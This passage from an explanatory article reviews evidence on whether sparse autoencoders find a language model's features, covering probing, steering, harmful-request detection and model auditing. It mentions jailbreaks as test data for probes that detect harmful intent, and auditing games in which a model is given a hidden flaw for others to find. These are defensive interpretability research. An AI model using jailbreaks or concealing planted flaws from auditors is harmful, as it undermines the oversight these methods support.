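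Gao and colleagues propose to connect a dense model to a sparse one with bridges, linear maps that translate between the two models' activations. They train the sparse model and the bridges together, so that a computation can switch between the models at any layer and still predict text well. Auditors could then study the sparse model to learn about the dense one, but their findings would apply to the dense model only if both models perform the same steps between bridges, which good predictions alone can't establish.

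## What do practical tasks show about the features?

Much of the case against SAEs comes from tasks outside the three purposes, such as detecting harmful requests or making a model write about a chosen subject. Researchers tried these tasks because they reasoned that if SAEs find the concepts a model uses, they should help people do something with the model better than they could before. In 2025, several large comparisons found that simpler methods worked better.

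### Probing under difficult conditions

An ordinary linear probe can use every direction in an activation, so when its training data are scarce or misleading, it may learn patterns that don't hold elsewhere. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) expected SAEs to help here, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful latents has fewer accidental patterns to learn. They tested this on the 113 yes-or-no tasks that the sae-probes metric now uses, which range from recognising basketball players' names to judging whether a headline appeared on the front page.

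For each task, the researchers recorded Gemma-2-9B's activation at the last token of each text. They trained the SAE probes on 16 or 128 latents, chosen as in SAEBench's sparse probing metric. They trained five kinds of baseline classifier, from logistic regression to small neural networks, on the raw activations. The score was AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

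Comparing the best SAE probe with the best baseline on the test data would favour whichever side had more methods, because each extra method is another chance to score well by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues instead chose a method for each task as a practitioner would, using scores on separate validation data, and recorded only that method's test score. They did this once with the baselines alone and once with the SAE probes added. With plentiful, balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score was slightly lower than with the baselines alone.

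SAE probes didn't help under difficult conditions either:

| Condition | What varied | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples positive | No meaningful gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No meaningful gain |
| Shifted data | 8 tasks with altered test texts, such as translations | Worse than logistic regression |

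When labels are noisy or the data shift, a practitioner couldn't use the validation data to choose a method because they don't resemble the test data. In these two conditions, Kantamneni and colleagues compared logistic regression directly with a single SAE probe.

Kantamneni and colleagues also found an apparent success that shrank when they improved the baseline. On 60 of the tasks, they gave the SAE probe each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, while the baselines still used only the last token. The SAE probe then beat the baselines on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. When they added a baseline that could also use the whole text, the SAE probe's share of wins fell to 8.7%.

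### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a similar result on a task with practical value. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B's activations to detect requests with harmful intent, including requests disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. The test data came from different collections than the training data and included jailbreaks that were not used in training. It also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

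A linear probe on the raw activations was almost perfect even on unfamiliar kinds of request, with an AUC above 0.999. The best single latent couldn't even fit the training data. Probes with about 20 latents did nearly as well as the linear probe on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, where Smith and colleagues had predicted they would do better. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap between these probes and the linear probe.

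The team decided to deprioritise fundamental SAE research, partly because of other negative results, including those on probing, steering and unlearning, and known flaws such as absorption. Smith and colleagues did not consider SAEs useless, but no longer expected them to transform interpretability and suspected that the field had invested too much in them.

The comparison slightly understates how useful the SAEs were. While preparing the data, the team noticed that a latent for question marks separated the two classes well, because only the harmless examples contained questions. They corrected this and other differences in formatting before training the final probes. Without the SAE, the linear probe might have relied on question marks and done worse on unfamiliar requests.

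### Steering

Steering means changing a model's activations while it writes, to bring a chosen concept into the text. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods for steering Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and methods for detecting whether a text contains a concept. For each layer tested, they took 500 concepts from the automatically written labels of public SAE latents. GPT-4o mini wrote example texts containing each concept.

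A language model rated each steered response from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a response rated 2, 2 and 0 scores zero. The table shows averages over two layers of each model.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | – | 0.615 |
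| ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Difference in means is the simplest of the supervised methods. It subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and uses the result as a direction.

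The SAEs' poor detection score is mostly due to the latents' automatic labels. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the latent, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. They acknowledge that automatic labels often describe individual words and miss more abstract properties. Counting words reached 0.914 without using the network, so the detection task is a weak test of whether a method has found the network's features.

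Choosing latents with labelled examples didn't improve steering. But a direction that identifies a concept doesn't necessarily steer well. The linear probe was one of the best detectors, yet it scored well below the SAE on steering and was among the worst methods for that task.

Jørgensen and Hansen published a partial rebuttal in *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026). They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they looked for a tag that matched the posts on which the latent fired often. They kept the 50 best matches among the latents that also passed a test for influence on the model's output. When they steered Gemma-2-9B with these latents, the scores for several forums were about as high as AxBench's LoRA score, but prompting still did better.

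This result shows that some SAE latents steer much better than AxBench suggested. But the LoRA score comes from AxBench's own concepts, and the Stack Exchange topics may be easier, since prompting also scored higher on them than on AxBench's concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen answer that the SAEs nearly caught up with prompting on the rating for including the concept, which easier topics alone wouldn't explain.

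How the concepts were selected matters more. AxBench starts with a concept and requires each method to produce it, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen searched for pairs of latents and tags that fit well. Their method can find good latents for baseball and chess without finding one for the concept a user wants.

Removing the test of influence on the output lowered the scores only modestly, so latents that matched a tag usually steered the output towards it too. By contrast, in the experiments of Guo and colleagues, latents chosen by correlation had less effect than those chosen by gradient. The tasks differ, though. Making a model mention baseball is easier than changing its answer to a factual question, because many interventions could succeed.

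### From a failed task to bad features

The probing results imply that SAEs have learned the wrong features only if three uncertain assumptions hold: the concept is a feature of the network, the network represents it as a feature at the layer tested, and access to the right features would help a classifier.

A linear probe can detect a concept that isn't a single feature, because it can add up many weak clues. Suppose that no feature for harmful intent exists, but 200 independent features each differ by 0.2 standard deviations between harmful and harmless requests. A linear probe that uses all 200 can reach an AUC of about 0.98, but one limited to 20 of them reaches only about 0.74, even if a perfect SAE supplies the exact strength of each feature. Smith and colleagues list this as a possible explanation, along with the possibility that their SAEs blurred or missed the relevant features.

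The choice of layer can have a similar effect. Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 for every task because their baselines did best there. If the network represents a concept with a few features at layer 12 but spreads it across many at layer 20, a dense probe can still combine them at layer 20, but a sparse one can't. A fairer comparison would use validation data to choose the layer separately for each kind of probe.

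Sam Marks, who led the work on sparse feature circuits, disputed the assumption about classifiers in a discussion of the DeepMind results. He thought sparse probes might not generalise much better than dense ones even if an SAE decomposed activations perfectly into understandable parts. In his view, the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts, which isn't a claim about SAEs. He still valued the negative results as evidence about the limits of interpretability in general. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly concede that even a model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage.

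One of the DeepMind researchers replied that he would have been satisfied if the SAE probes had come close to the linear probe. A large gap suggested to him that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a true concept in the model or because the SAEs were bad. This is a good practical argument, since either explanation would disappoint anyone who wants to monitor a model for harmful intent. But only the second would be a failure to take features out of superposition, because in the first the SAE has correctly left out a feature that doesn't exist.

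Another result from the same experiment doesn't depend on most of these assumptions. Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's full reconstruction, so it could combine any number of latents. On familiar requests, its AUC was only 0.002 lower than that of a probe on the original activation, but on unfamiliar requests it was 0.048 lower. The reconstruction had therefore lost information about harmful intent, whether or not harmful intent is a single feature. This is evidence that the SAE doesn't describe the activation accurately, however well its latents separate concepts.

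Researchers could test the assumption about classifiers by giving a sparse probe a perfect dictionary. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest doing this with small models whose features are known, such as models trained on board games. If sparse probes still lost to dense ones there, we could learn little about SAEs from their losses on language models. A commenter on the DeepMind post suggested predicting the model's own behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request. The target would then depend on the model's concept of harm, which might differ slightly from the concept used in the labels.

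### Known and unknown concepts

In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) offer a more general explanation of the negative results. In probing, steering and unlearning, the researcher names a concept in advance and tries to detect, add or remove it. Other methods have obvious advantages at these tasks. A linear probe can use information that the SAE's reconstruction loses, and prompting works well because developers train models to follow instructions. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are more promising when the researcher doesn't yet know which concept to look for.

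A discovery can involve a familiar concept. For example, a researcher who knows what surprise is may not know that it predicts how many people click on a headline. An SAE trained on headlines provides a list of candidate concepts, such as protests, economic inequality or questions that begin with "how to", and the researcher can check which ones predict clicks. Researchers can use the same approach to look for topics that distinguish one political party's speeches from another's. A linear probe can't be used to start this search, because it needs a labelled concept first. Peng and colleagues also count it as discovery to study what a model represents while it adds numbers or plans a rhyme.

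A fair test of SAEs for discovery compares them with other ways of finding unexpected patterns, and their advantage there has been smaller than it first seemed. In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets, the task was to tell human writing from text written by ChatGPT. An SAE latent that mostly fires on punctuation did this well (AUC 0.82). By examining it, they noticed that the AI texts in the dataset usually ended with a full stop, while the human texts often ended with a space. They then ran an ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it also responded most strongly to punctuation.

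Another example comes from a standard dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A latent that seems to detect bad grammar often disagreed with the labels, and many of the disputed sentences were ungrammatical. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, their majority disagreed with a quarter of the labels. Logistic regression could also identify labelling errors, but the latent was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences, which makes sense because the SAE had learned without seeing the labels. The two were about equally accurate overall, so the latent must have been less accurate on the correctly labelled sentences.

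SAEs may still save time in this kind of work. Public databases already describe many latents, and an SAE can reveal several separate patterns where a single probe shows only the strongest mixture. But the descriptions can mislead. One latent identified Italian places with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so someone searching the descriptions for Italy would have missed it.

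Auditing a model is a more demanding form of discovery because the auditor wants to learn about the network, not only about a text. Researchers can practise with an auditing game, in which one team gives a model a hidden flaw and others try to find it. Marks reports that SAEs at first seemed to be the best available technique for the game he helped run in 2025, but that searching the training data by meaning, known as semantic search, turned out to be a good baseline. He concluded that understanding the training data without interpretability was easier than he had realised. An outside auditor without access to the training data can't search it, so SAEs could still be valuable in that case.

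When a laboratory reports that SAEs helped it find a problem in a model, that is evidence that SAEs can be useful in an audit. To show that SAEs are better than the alternatives, the laboratory would also have to report what a second team found in the same time without them. One participant in the DeepMind discussion thought it unclear whether SAEs generate better hypotheses than methods that need only the model's outputs and don't require expensive training first.

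Marks sees most of the value of interpretability in cases where we know which concept we want to remove but have no data that separate it from another. These cases fall between acting on known concepts and discovering unknown ones. For example, in the biased training data for SAEBench's SCR metric, gender always matches profession. A person can still read the descriptions of the latents a classifier uses and remove those about gender. Marks and his colleagues did this successfully with SAEs, but researchers later found that deleting gendered words from the text also works well. Marks takes this as a sign that the task was easier than he had thought, not that the idea is wrong. Another commenter doubted that the problem would often arise in practice, since people willing to put a lot of effort into interpretability could create better data instead.

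Success at discovery is weak evidence that the latents match the network's features. A researcher who wants hypotheses about headlines can test each one on the headlines, so even a latent that mixes two concepts can be a useful hint. Smith and colleagues point out that one can explore a dataset with an SAE from a different model, because the aim is to learn about the data. The match between latents and features matters more in an audit. If a latent for deception fires, the auditor needs to know whether the network uses that concept, and only an intervention can show this.

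### Evidence about the features themselves

The comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning test only how useful SAEs are. Prompting would probably beat SAEs at steering even if every latent matched a feature exactly. The average over 113 probing tasks is also little help in judging the features, since many tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, probably don't correspond to a single feature.

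The comparison between SAE latents and difference in means is more relevant because both methods steer by adding one direction to the activation. The higher score for difference in means suggests that the network often has a better direction for a concept than the latent meant to represent it. This evidence is limited because both scores are low, and a difference in means can include many related concepts that make the subject more likely to come up.

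Jørgensen and Hansen's experiment provides some evidence in favour of SAEs. If strengthening a latent labelled "baseball" makes the model write about baseball, the latent has the effect its label suggests. But their ratings measure only whether the response is fluent, relevant and includes the intended subject. Unlike the tests that swapped cities' countries and continents, they don't measure whether other concepts stay unchanged, so a latent that mixes baseball with American sport in general could score well.

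The most informative probing result about separation comes from a latent for living rooms, which Kantamneni and colleagues tested on recognising texts that contain the phrase "living room". Its AUC was 0.99 in English but fell to 0.64 when they translated the texts into French. The latent didn't fire on the French phrase at all, and in a test with 15 other languages it was always most active in English.

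They first checked whether the SAE probe had failed because it also relied on irrelevant latents, such as one for scientific equipment. Removing those raised the AUC by only 0.024, so the main latent's failure to recognise French was the larger problem. This may be due to splitting or absorption, in which the SAE has no latent that fires on the concept in every language. Or the SAE may be accurate, and the network treats the English and French phrases separately at this layer. One could test this by finding a direction for the concept using English text alone, then checking whether removing it also changes what the model writes about a living room in French. If it does, the network has a shared feature that this latent doesn't capture.
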